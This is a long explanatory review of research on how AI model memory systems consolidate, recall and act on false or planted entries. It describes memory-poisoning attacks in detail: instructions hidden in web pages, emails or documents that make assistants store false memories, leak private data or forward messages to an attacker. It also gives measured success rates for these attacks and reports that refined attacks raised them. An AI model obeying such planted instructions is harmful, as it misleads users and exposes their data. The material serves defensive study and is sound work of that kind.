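The dreaming job that Anthropic offers developers merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights. Taking the latest value makes sense for a user's address but is riskier for claims from the web, where the newest page may be the least reliable. If the store held a correct note from March that the Halden was certified, the job could replace it with the false claim from June. A developer can give the job instructions about what to merge and what to leave unchanged, and could use them to preserve sources and dates.

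*MEMOIR* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. Its merging prompt tells the model to keep both of two conflicting statements, with their dates and conditions, and not to choose a winner. The merged text then has to pass three checks before it replaces the originals:

- At least 60% of the votes from a panel of model judges must say that nothing is missing.
- At least 45% of the content words must survive.
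- The new text can be at most 90% as long as the old entries together.

The word check alone would not catch a conclusion that leaves out its source. Shortening "A site reports that the Halden has lost its certificate" to "Halden lost its certificate" keeps three of the five content words, or 60%, so the judges would have to notice that the conclusion no longer mentions the site.

Information stored next to the text can also disappear. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a product whose merging step rebuilt each record's extra data from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped all others, including the count of earlier records supporting each guideline. Separately, the software counted a supporting record twice if the model repeated that record's number during a merge. With web claims, an error like the second could make one page look like two independent sources. The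 developers now run automated tests to check that merging preserves this information. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems lose track of sources most often when they organize and compress records, and that no later stage can recover the lost sources.

Repeated merging can damage even a memory store that started from correct material. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 33 visual puzzles, each of which it could solve without memory in at least one of ten runs. The model turned its experience into written lessons, with correct solutions available throughout. After one pass through the puzzles, it solved only 22 of them in at least one of ten runs, and after ten passes it solved 20. Its average success rate fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5%.

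The number of rewrites mattered as well. On simulated household tasks, memory that the model updated batch by batch scored 17 to 38 points lower than memory it wrote in one pass over the same material. These experiments tested lessons about solving problems, so they don't measure what happens to facts about products. But Zhang and colleagues identify one cause that could easily apply to both, which is that a rewrite drops the conditions under which a statement holds. For example, if one filter model's certificate had expired, a merged note might attribute the problem to the whole brand.

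### Conclusions that outlive their evidence

A memory system can also store a conclusion that appears in none of the records it came from. *Generative Agents*, a 2023 system for simulating human behaviour, stored both experiences and "reflections", broader conclusions the model drew from several experiences. Consolidation jobs now add similar insights to memory stores.

Many current systems do something similar whenever they write memories. According to *Forget the Lineage* (2026), they recall related memories, show them to the model with the new messages, and ask it for new records, so "memories are written from memories". In one test, a memory writer produced 967 derived memories from 2,795 conversation turns. Deleting an original message does not delete the memories derived from it.

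Suppose the store contains "Halden lost its certificate" and "User planned to fit a Halden in the cottage". A background process might combine them into "Cottage needs another brand of filter", which contains neither "Halden" nor "certificate". If someone later deletes both original notes, the new one can remain in the store and keep affecting recommendations, with nothing left to explain it.

A derived conclusion can become wrong even if every record was true when the system wrote it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, built simulated histories in which an agent checks software before publishing it. A program library passes because a component it uses passes, and the component passes because its signing key is valid. Many sessions later, a notice says that the key is no longer valid, without mentioning the library. Their rule for whether a version v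 passes at time t is

pass_t(v) = own_t(v) ∧ ⋀ pass_t(u)

Here own_t(v) means that nothing is wrong with v itself, and the large ∧ ("and") covers every version u that v directly depends on, so a single failure anywhere in its chain of dependencies makes v fail too. An agent that stored its memory as separate facts published 62% of the items that failed only because of something they depended on. The rate was 55% when the failure was one step away and 71% when it was three or more steps away.

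The best time to record what a conclusion depends on is when the system writes it, because the system still has the evidence. Wang and colleagues had their memory writer store these dependencies with each result, and it captured 99.8% of them when the user supplied them alongside the check. Using them cut the share of wrongly published items to 0.3%. When the dependencies came up in a different session from the check, that share rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. A system that summarizes the Halden conversation days later could have the same problem if the page is no longer in the transcript.

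Recording which evidence a conclusion depended on doesn't show that the evidence was reliable. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates what influenced a conclusion from what supports it, and points out that a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. A link from the cottage note back to the review site would let someone find the source, but they would still have to judge whether the site was right.

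According to *PACMI* (2026), existing benchmarks test whether a system notices a direct conflict between old and new information, but none tests whether it can find the other memories that an outdated record has affected. *PACMI*'s own benchmark uses manually supplied links between records. Inferring those links from the text of stored memories remains future work, so a builder who doesn't save them at the start can't yet count on software to reconstruct them.

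## Recalling a stored conclusion and using it in a later answer

A false note has no effect on an answer until the software puts it back into the model's input. When the user asks about a filter for the cottage, the software has to pick the Halden note from the store. The model then uses the note or disregards it, and its input may also include a web page that contradicts the note.

### Three ways to recall a memory

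The simplest way to recall stored conclusions is to load all of them. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test that shares some authors with *Hidden in Memory*, reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually seem to do this, judging by system prompts that people have extracted from them. The software adds a fixed set of memories to the input at the start of each conversation. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes the same design in personal agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, where the memory file is part of the system prompt, so the agent can use any entry without searching. OpenClaw's daily notes, which can include text from the web, are an exception because the agent has to search for them.

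This method includes every relevant memory, but it also inserts irrelevant ones, such as the Halden note in a conversation about tax returns, and a large store won't fit in the context window. The second method therefore ranks the memories by their similarity to the user's question and inserts the top few, often three to ten. A variant inserts every memory above a minimum similarity.

In the third method, a language model reads the question and the candidate memories and picks the ones to pass on. This method can use meaning that a similarity score misses, but it requires an extra model call, and the model can pick the wrong memories.

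According to OpenAI, ChatGPT searches a user's history for relevant context only when doing so is likely to improve the answer. OpenAI doesn't explain how ChatGPT determines this, so an outsider can't predict which questions will make it recall the Halden note.

### A ranking worked by hand

Systems that rank by similarity usually compare embeddings with a measure called cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

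To get a · b, the software multiplies the two lists of numbers position by position and adds up the results. The length of a, written |a|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. With the numbers used here, the similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists with nothing in common.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a person can't usually tell what any one of them stands for. This invented example uses three, which stand for household equipment, buying and travel. Each list of three numbers is a vector of length 5, to keep the arithmetic easy.

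| Memory | Embedding | "Which filter should I buy?" (3, 4, 0) | "When does the railway museum open?" (0, 0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden water filter lost its certificate | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 | 0 |
| User has a gas stove | (5, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |
| User books the cheapest trains | (0, 3, 4) | 0.48 | 0.80 |

For the Halden memory and the first question, the sum is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 24. Dividing by 5 × 5 gives 0.96, the highest score in that column. A system that recalls one memory per question would give the model the Halden note for the filter question and the train note for the museum question.

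When asked about the museum, a system that always recalls two memories would recall the note about trains and then a memory that scored zero, which could be the Halden note. A minimum score of 0.5 would prevent this, but the system would still recall the gas stove memory when answering about filters.

The wording of a memory also affects whether the software finds it. The note in the table has two more words than the version the assistant saved earlier, "Halden lost its certificate". The shorter note would probably score lower if the encoder's training data didn't include the brand, because little in the note would link it to water filters. Making notes clearer is good practice for other reasons, but it also makes false notes easier to recall.

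### What the model receives

After recall, the software writes the chosen memories into the model's input as ordinary text, often in the system prompt, before the user's question. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of planted memories, uses a typical layout, with the recalled records under the heading "Relevant memory" and the current task after them. The instructions tell the model to use memory where it directly helps, to ignore it otherwise, and not to describe it in the answer.

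In such a layout, the Halden note could look like established background because it is labeled as relevant and appears next to notes that are probably true, such as the one about the stove. It may also have lost its source and any sign of doubt when the memory writer shortened it.

The user may not notice that a memory was involved. If the model only recommends two other brands, the answer contains no false statement for the user to question. ChatGPT can list sources under a response, including past chats and saved memories, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the answer. The list is also missing when a user shares the conversation through a link, so a friend who opens the link can't see that an old memory influenced the recommendation.

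### When a memory and a newer source disagree

If the assistant searches the web again, it may find a page showing that the Halden is certified. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on this kind of conflict. They wrote 300 scenarios, each with three possible actions. In one scenario, a user's meeting has moved to Room B, but the memory still lists Room A. Half the scenarios included a current and correct entry, such as one from a calendar.

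| Share of trials in which the model followed the outdated memory | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No current information in the input | 92% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Current information present, plain outdated memory | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Current information present, outdated memory made to look as current as possible | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

In the first row, which is the cottage conversation without a new search, the models almost always followed the memory. When correct information was also present, three of the four models completely ignored a plain outdated note, but the larger models did worst when the note looked recent.

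Hu and Ramachandran tested all 16 combinations of four features to find out which mattered. The two larger models followed the note in more trials when it was dated later than the current entry, with increases of 52 and 56 percentage points, compared with 26 and 15 points for the two smaller models. Dating the note one day later was enough, and even later dates added little. The larger models could read the dates correctly and tell which was newer.

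Removing the label that identified the text as notes made models follow it more often, by 23 to 39 points depending on the model. An official-sounding source added only 11 to 14 points. Placing the note first made the smallest model follow it more often and the two largest follow it less often. In a follow-up test, restoring the label removed the effect of the later date, so a plain label seems worth including. The models also followed outdated text that had no memory label, so the problem isn't limited to memory.

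Dates can make a false stored claim look newer than a correct source. Software often dates a memory by when it saved it rather than when the source appeared. If the assistant saved the false Halden note in July and later finds a correct page from the certifying body dated March, the note looks newer. A builder could also store the source's date, but the false article is from June and would still look newer than the March page.

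These were small models, and Hu and Ramachandran put the current information in the prompt instead of having the models fetch it from a web page. The scenarios also had a clear correct action. The task is harder for a model that finds three web pages about a certificate, two of them vague.

Larger models have trouble with outdated memories too. *STALE* (2026) uses 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions to test whether assistants notice that a newer fact has made a memory invalid. The best model scored 55.2%, according to Hu and Ramachandran. Models could recognize that a memory was out of date and still not apply the new information. They were also easily misled by questions that assumed the outdated fact was true. A user who remembers the assistant's earlier advice might well ask, "Since the Halden isn't certified, what should I get?" That wording would reinforce the memory when the model has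 a chance to correct it.

### Memories applied where they don't belong

A memory can also distort an answer it has nothing to do with. The user might ask for help with a school project that lists every filter on the market, and the assistant might leave out the Halden because of a purchase the user once considered.

For *PersistBench*, Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models for three kinds of failure, using 500 cases that each paired a question with a set of memories, ten on average. In 200 cases, a memory from one part of the user's life could intrude on a question about another. In another 200, the memories contained a belief or personal attribute, but the question called for an objective answer. The remaining 100 needed a memory to answer well, so a model couldn't do well by ignoring every memory.

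The median model let an irrelevant memory affect its answer in 53% of cases in the first group and deferred to the user's stored beliefs or attributes in 97.8% of cases in the second. In the third group, it failed to properly use a helpful memory in 16.5% of cases. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates in the first two groups, at 4% and 59%, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using helpful memories.

These rates probably overstate how often such failures happen in everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations that made models fail, and in the first two groups they counted a failure if any of three responses went wrong. When they randomly swapped memories between cases, intrusions became 2 to 12 times less common, which suggests that a memory is most likely to intrude when it is thematically related to the question.

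The second group is closest to the Halden case. The model might defer to a memory such as "User thinks the Halden is unsafe" when the user asks a neutral question about the filter. But the tests covered users' own beliefs, and a conclusion from a web page may have a weaker or stronger effect.

Pulipaka and colleagues also compared the three recall methods. The average intrusion rate was 50% with all memories in the input and 31% when a separate model chose the memories. However, having a model choose raised the failure rate on helpful memories from 19% to 27%. It also barely changed how often models deferred to stored beliefs, probably because the selecting model passes on beliefs that are relevant to the question, such as a belief about water filters when the question is about water filters.

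Making similarity-based recall much stricter, with a minimum similarity of 0.6, reduced intrusions to zero and deference to stored beliefs from 88% to 14%. But the system then failed on 97% of the questions that needed a memory, up from 20%, which is nearly the same result as switching memory off.

### How a memory can shape the next search

A memory can also affect which evidence the assistant finds. OpenAI states that ChatGPT may use relevant details from memory to write a more useful search query, for example by adding a location or dietary preference to a search for restaurants.

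OpenAI documents this only for details about the user. A stored conclusion about a product could plausibly have the same effect, because both may reach the model as lines of text in the same block, but that is an inference. With the Halden note in its input, an assistant might search for "certified water filters other than Halden". The results would then contain little about the Halden and might omit the certifying body's page, which could correct the error.

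Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested something close to this. They built small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents, with a search tool and a question whose answer they knew. They compared trials in which the user suggested a wrong answer at the start with trials in which the user suggested nothing. The question and documents were the same in both, and the model could make up to eight searches or page openings before answering.

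| Model | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | Drop in trials where the search returned opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | 55.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 points | 41.0 points |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 points | 9.5 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 points | 0.5 points |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 points | None |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 points | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | None | None |

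The two GPT-5.6 models often wrote queries that didn't find the evidence against the suggestion. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku found that evidence about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers, either because they didn't open the documents or because they opened them and kept to the suggestion. The three larger Claude models in the table were unaffected. Letting a model search may not correct a false starting point, though the size of the problem clearly depends on the model.

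Xiao and Yu also tried telling models to look for opposing evidence or to read both sides. Some models then opened more of the opposing documents and became less accurate. In other cases, accuracy improved with little change in what the model opened.

Models also adopted the wrong answer more often when a document supporting it appeared above the correct one in the search results instead of below it. The increase was 7.6 to 66 points in the nine models with a clear effect. When Xiao and Yu supplied all the documents in full, without a search, only one of the ten models showed a clear effect of order. A query influenced by a false memory could push pages that agree with the memory to the top, which would add the effect of order to the first.

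In these tests, the user introduced the wrong idea in the same conversation. The tests therefore don't show whether a model would give a recalled note less weight than something the user has just typed, or trust the note more because it looks like background information.

### Errors that return to the store

An assistant may save new conclusions after a search, and these can depend on conclusions it recalled earlier. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that recalled memories influence an agent's next action, such as a search query, and that the action and its result influence what the agent stores next. One bad entry can therefore affect the store for many steps afterwards.

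Suppose the assistant recalls the Halden note, searches for other brands and recommends one, adding that the Halden has lost its certificate. The user has no reason to object. The memory writer then processes the new conversation and finds the claim again, this time with a later date and no mention of the review site. A background process might treat two conversations as better support than one, although the claim in both came from a single page.

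*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) tested parts of this loop in simulated conversations between users and four support models with memory. The models brought up details from earlier conversations, and users either confirmed them or didn't object, which entrenched wrong details along with right ones. A small pilot with people suggested the same pattern. These details were about the users themselves, so users would probably object even less often to a false claim about a certificate.

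An agent can also stop testing a conclusion once it has stored it. *CaliMem* (2026) describes an agent that looked for the best way to prepare scientific data. It tried two alternatives to using 2,000 genes, and both lowered the score. Its memory then included the claim that 2,000 was already the best choice, which the agent read before every later decision. The measurements were accurate, but the conclusion was broader than two trials could support. Similarly, an assistant that has stored "the Halden is uncertified" as an established fact would have no reason to look it up.

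In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a related process they call error reproduction. An agent derives a faulty rule from its experience, acts on it, and then derives the same kind of rule from the results. Deleting the rule may not be enough, because the agent can derive it again from the records of what it did. Their alternative stores only the agent's actions and their outcomes, and generates new guidance for each task. It succeeded more often on new tasks than the other memory designs they tested and used the fewest model calls on average.

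*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents tend to follow recalled records of similar tasks, so errors in those records spread to new tasks. Even a record that looks correct can mislead an agent when the new task differs from the old one. Selectively adding and deleting records improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points across three agents.

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) examines systems in which the agent, or a similar model, grades the agent's past work, and the grades influence which memories the agent reuses. If the model that accepted the false claim about the Halden also grades the resulting recommendation, it will probably give it a high grade, since the recommendation follows from the claim.

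None of these experiments tested the whole sequence, in which an assistant stores a claim from a web page, the claim shapes a later search, and the assistant then stores it again with more confidence. Some evidence supports each step, but how often the whole sequence occurs is unknown.

### Whether a larger store dilutes a false memory

Gao and colleagues tested whether a false note stops affecting later answers as the memory store fills up. They used two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, and two models, GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B. They planted false or harmful content among 50, 200 or 500 other records, then gave the model a task that the planted content could corrupt. About 10% of the other records came from the same field as the task.

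Increasing the number of records from 50 to 500 reduced the share of corrupted answers by 11 to 25 percentage points, depending on the system and model. With 500 records, 39 to 44% of answers were still corrupted. The share of correct answers on clean tasks also fell by 1 to 8 points, probably because useful memories had become harder to find too.

The effect has limits because recall by similarity compares memories with the question. Only other notes that match a question about water filters can push the Halden note out of the top three, so 400 notes about travel and cooking won't. In these tests, growing the store from 50 to 500 records added about 45 from the same field. A person who rarely buys water filters might have no competing notes.

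The search method mattered more than the size of the store. The Mem0 results above came from a hybrid search, which ranks the records once by matching words and once by embeddings, then combines the two rankings. When Gao and colleagues used embeddings alone, corruption at 500 records fell to about 21%, and the models also did better on clean tasks. Planted content may share distinctive words with the later task, which would make a word search rank it higher, but the tests don't isolate that cause.

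A false claim in a single record, like the Halden note, was easier to dilute than one that lay dormant until a particular situation arose. For GPT-5 with embeddings alone, as the number of records rose from 50 to 500, corruption fell from 20.8% to 11.8% for single records and from 50.6% to 32.3% for dormant ones.

The number of recalled records also affects accuracy and corruption. In a separate test with a simpler store, accuracy on clean tasks was very low when the software recalled no records, rose when it recalled one, and then stayed about the same. Corruption kept increasing as the software recalled more. It increased most steeply when the attacker had split harmful content across several records, because these had to reach the model together. Recalling fewer records therefore reduced the risk with little loss of accuracy, though assistants that have to combine many facts would lose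 more.

### When a correct memory helps

When a stored conclusion is right, the same habits help the user. In the scenarios without current information, Hu and Ramachandran's models chose the correct action in 35 to 37% of trials without a memory, about what guessing would achieve, and in 94 to 100% with a correct memory. Similarly, if the assistant had checked the certifying body's register and stored "Halden certificate valid until 2028", it could answer the cottage question correctly without searching.

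It is less clear whether that note would protect the user from a false page found later. Hu and Ramachandran always made the current entry the correct one, so they never tested a correct older entry against a false newer one. Since their larger models tended to follow whichever text had the later date, a new false page might well override an older correct note.

There is better evidence that correct memories can keep false ones out of the store. One of the defences that Gao and colleagues tested compares each new record with trusted memories before saving it, and calculates a risk score:

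risk = min(1, 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u)

Here, *a* measures how many words the new record shares with a trusted memory, *s* shows whether the two contain different structured details, such as web or email addresses, and *u* shows whether the new record contains words such as "replace" or "switch". The system rejects the record if the score exceeds 0.58. This check reduced corrupted answers from 62.6% to 20.1% across all cases, and from 45.4% to 4.8% for single, directly harmful records. Accuracy on clean tasks fell by less than one point.

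However, the check would do little against the Halden page. "Halden lost its certificate" contains no address and no word like "replace", so s and u are both zero. Even if every word matched a trusted memory, the score would be only 0.45, and the system would save the false note alongside the correct one. A check that compared meanings might catch the contradiction.

Any such check also depends on which memories the system trusts. Gao and colleagues started each test with correct memories. If the system stored the false note about the Halden first and trusted it, the check could reject the correction.

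## Testing whether planted text is stored, recalled and acted on

A false note changes a later answer only if the assistant stores it, recalls it and uses it. Suppose an assistant stores the Halden note in 90 of 100 trials but never changes a recommendation because of it. Researchers would find a serious problem if they checked only the memory store, but none if they checked only later answers.

Researchers therefore measure three rates. The write rate is the share of trials in which the system stores the planted content. The recall rate is the share of stored items that reach the model's input in a later session, and the use rate is the share of recalled items that change the answer or action. Together they give the share of trials in which the whole attack works:

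end-to-end rate = write rate × recall rate × use rate

Multiplying the rates of storage, recall and action gives the exact share of trials in which a model acts on planted text, provided each rate covers only the items that passed the step before. If researchers measure the three rates on separate samples, the product is an approximation. A high rate at one step doesn't mean the overall rate is high. A model that acts on 90% of recalled notes but stores only 1% of planted ones will act on planted text in fewer than 1% of trials.

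### The design of *Hidden in Memory*

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka and colleagues paired 700 documents with false memories that an attacker might want an assistant to store. The documents included ordinary news articles, court cases, emails, computer code and Wikipedia pages. The attacker could add text to one document but could not see the user's memories or take part in later conversations. The added text was always an instruction to store the false memory. The user then asked a normal question about the document.

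Of the 700 memories, 500 were meant to influence conversations. They attributed to the user a liking for a brand, a distrust of its competitor, a political belief or an invented personal detail such as a large debt. The other 200 were meant to make an agent do something harmful later, such as copying files to an outside address or changing a number in a report.

Most of the 500 were false statements about the user, but some resembled the Halden note. A memory that the user believes a restaurant chain has a food safety problem is also a claim about the chain. A few of the final versions accuse a company of wrongdoing without mentioning the user. The results group these with the other commercial memories, which were among the easiest to plant. Averaged over several attacks and defences, GPT-5.4 stored 43% of the commercial memories and 35% of the invented personal details.

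Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models, each with two ways of saving memories. In one, the answering model saved them with a tool. In the other, a separate program selected what to save after reading the user's question and the model's answer, but not the document.

| Share of planted memories stored | Conversation, model writes | Conversation, separate program writes | Agent action, model writes | Agent action, separate program writes |
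|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

Keeping the document away from the memory writer lowered the write rate for every model, but often not by much. The planted text could still get the answering model to repeat the false memory in its answer, where the memory writer would find it. The write rate also depended heavily on which memory writer was used. In a smaller comparison of five, it ranged from 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The main results used Flash-Lite, so a more cautious memory writer would probably have stored less.

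Pulipaka and colleagues got these rates with an attack they had already refined on other documents. They also tried a simpler attack, which put the false memory in a fake user review at the end of the document. When the answering model wrote the memories itself, GPT-5.5 stored only 4% of the conversation memories from the fake reviews and Sonnet stored none, but DeepSeek still stored 79%. A low write rate in a test may therefore mean only that the attack was weak.

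The software around a model also mattered. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything in a setup that imitated ChatGPT, but it stored less when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it the instructions and document format of Claude or Gemini. The 99.8% figure may therefore not apply to GPT-5.5 in other products.

### Related and unrelated questions

To measure recall and use, Pulipaka and colleagues placed 400 of the false memories among harmless ones and started new conversations without the original document. A simulated user asked three to six connected questions to test the conversation memories, and the model worked on a task in a simulated workspace to test the agent memories. Half the questions and tasks were on a topic related to the memory, and the other half were unrelated.

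| Model | Conversation memories recalled (related / unrelated) | Conversation memories used once recalled (related / unrelated) | Agent memories recalled (related / unrelated) | Agent memories used once recalled (related / unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% / 5% | 42% / 0% | 98% / 13% | 83% / 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% / 6% | 54% / 0% | 96% / 13% | 79% / 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% / 6% | 69% / 2% | 94% / 14% | 60% / 6% |
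| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% / 3% | 83% / 5% | 95% / 13% | 89% / 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% / 8% | 78% / 5% | 95% / 18% | 82% / 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% / 5% | 85% / 6% | 95% / 15% | 80% / 11% |

The paper's introduction gives 60–89% as the rate at which agents recall planted memories. In the paper's table, that range is how often agents used the memories on related tasks, and the recall rates are 94–98%.

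Sonnet stored far fewer planted memories than GPT-5.5, but it used conversation memories more often than GPT-5.5 did once they were in its input. A developer who relied on Sonnet's low storage rate would have little protection against a false memory that came in some other way, such as an import from another assistant.

For GPT-5.5, with the model writing its own memories and a related question, the three rates give

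0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

So a planted memory would influence about half of such conversations. The use rate of 54% has a margin of error of 10 percentage points, which alone would put that share between 40% and 59%. For an unrelated question, the share would be 0.998 × 0.06 × 0 = 0.

That zero doesn't depend on low recall. Many products load every memory at the start of a conversation, which would raise the recall rate from 6% to 100%, but GPT-5.5 didn't use the conversation memories on unrelated questions even when it had them. A note about the Halden would probably not affect the answer to a question about museum opening hours either. But the question about the cottage is the kind of related question on which planted memories worked best.

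Multiplying rates from separate samples can give a wrong answer if the memories a model stores differ from those used in the later steps. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore also ran all the steps in one continuous sequence. On related questions, conversation memories influenced 41–74% of cases, depending on the model. Multiplying the separate rates gives 39–78%, so multiplication works fairly well here. For agent memories, the full sequence succeeded in 3–66% of cases, compared with 4–79% from multiplication. On unrelated questions, success never exceeded 1% for conversation memories or 5% for agent memories.

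A language model judged whether each stored memory matched the attacker's aim and whether it had influenced the later session. When judging agent actions, the model agreed with human raters 97.5% of the time. Agreement was weaker for conversations, where influence can be as slight as a warmer tone about one brand.

### Attacks on live products

In September 2024, well before these experiments, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a planted instruction could make ChatGPT's Mac app store a standing order in its memory. In later conversations, the app followed that order and sent the user's messages to a server he controlled. OpenAI then blocked the route the app had used to send the messages, but an untrusted page could still get ChatGPT to store something in its memory.

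Pulipaka and colleagues also checked their attack by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. These are not general success rates, because the 25 cases were chosen from attacks that had already succeeded in the simulated setup. By comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64% of the planted conversation memories and under 7% of the agent memories in the main test. The check does show that attacks that succeed in the simulated setup mostly work on the real products too.

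The check covered only storage and dates from the spring of 2026. OpenAI introduced its new background memory in June, and Anthropic replaced Claude's memory system in August, so the results may not hold for the current version of either product.

### Different agents, different rates

Dash and colleagues tested two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases. Both agents used the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, the researchers checked the memory store for the planted content. They then asked a related question in a new session and counted how often the answer or action reflected that content. This rate combines recall and use, so a low value could mean that the agent never retrieved the memory or that it retrieved the memory but ignored it.

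The table multiplies the two rates to show how often planted text was both stored and acted on.

| What the planted text did | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and acted on | Hermes: stored | Hermes: stored and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to remember something | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
| Told the agent to remember something once the user gave a common reply | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
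| Repeated a message so that a summary would include it | 45% | 5% | 85% | 59% |
| Stated a false fact, with no instruction | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
| Described a past success that never happened | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
| Led the agent to save a harmful procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 36% |

Both agents used the same model, so the gap between them must come mainly from their design. Dash and colleagues point out that Hermes has looser rules about what to save and summarizes its history more often. It also inserts its memory into every new session, whereas the version of OpenClaw they tested recalled a memory only when the agent searched for it.

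In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) tested OpenClaw with user-supplied documents that contained a planted instruction to remember a rule, such as adding an outsider to every calendar event. OpenClaw stored the rule in 74% of trials, compared with 18% for direct commands in the test by Dash and colleagues. The two tests used different models and wording. In many of the MPBench cases, the software also labelled the planted text as untrusted outside data.

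Huang and colleagues found that the document's format also made a large difference. OpenClaw stored the rule in 99% of trials when it arrived as plain text, 67% when it was in a PDF and 54% when it was in an image. They suggest that the agent is more likely to treat text from a PDF or image as untrusted because that text goes through a tool first. A web page that an assistant fetches also arrives through a tool, so the lower figures may be the better guide to the Halden case.

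Once the rule was in memory, OpenClaw leaked private information in 56% of later sessions on average. Claude Code stored the rule in 67% of trials and then leaked information in 82% of later sessions. Huang and colleagues ran both programs with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the Claude Code results do not show how Anthropic's own models behave. They also chose the later tasks to match the stored rule.

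### One planted text over many later tasks

Most of these tests check only one later session, but a memory may stay in the store for months and change during that time. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) put one instruction, disguised as a preference or requirement, into a tool result and then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. In their introductory example, an email falsely claims that the user wants invoices forwarded to another address. The 155 task sequences covered office work, travel, banking and the chat program Slack.

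The main results come from GPT-5.6-Luna, one of the newer models in this group of studies, paired with five memory systems. A-MEM stores linked notes, and Graphiti builds a graph of facts. Letta always keeps part of its memory in the model's input, Mem0 extracts separate facts, and Memora links facts to the episodes they came from.

| Memory system | Planted text stored | Recalled, share of later tasks | Acted on, share of tasks where recalled | Acted on, share of all later tasks | Sequences with at least one harmful action |
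|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% |

Four of the systems stored the text almost every time, but Yang and colleagues also counted fragments, which makes their measure looser than the one in *Hidden in Memory*. The recall rate here covers all later tasks, including those where the text had not been stored, so multiplying it by the next column gives the share of all later tasks that went wrong, with no need to include a separate write rate.

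The largest differences came from recall. In one banking sequence, Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word, but its search returned only short facts from the graph, none of which contained it. A developer who inspected the store would have found the attack, even though the model never received it for that query.

The last two columns show how many sequences included the harmful action at least once and how often it occurred across all later tasks. In Letta, it occurred in only 17% of sequences but in 15% of all later tasks, so where the attack worked, it seems to have worked repeatedly. With A-MEM, the attack affected many more sequences but a smaller share of the tasks in each.

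Yang and colleagues then refined the attack for each memory system. The share of later tasks affected rose to 46% for Letta, 44% for A-MEM, 30% for Memora and 21% for Mem0, but only from 8% to 9% for Graphiti. Letta recalled the planted text only slightly more often, but the model followed it in 64% of the tasks where it appeared, up from 24%. The refined attacks also worked on three other models, including a DeepSeek version labelled July 31. None of the studies in this section tested the most capable models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

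When the agent obeyed the planted text, the record of that task could enter memory as a new copy. Later searches could then find both the copy and the original, and deleting the original would have left the copy behind. In Letta, after the attack had been refined, 53% of the tasks with recalled planted text included both an original entry and a later copy.

### Tests that begin with a poisoned memory

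In *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that shop and browse on simulated websites. These agents keep a raw record of what they saw and did, so they also store any instruction planted on a product page. The researchers matched each poisoned record with a later task on a different site and placed the record in the agent's memory beforehand. Their rates therefore measure how often agents use a planted instruction after recalling it, and can't be compared with end-to-end results.

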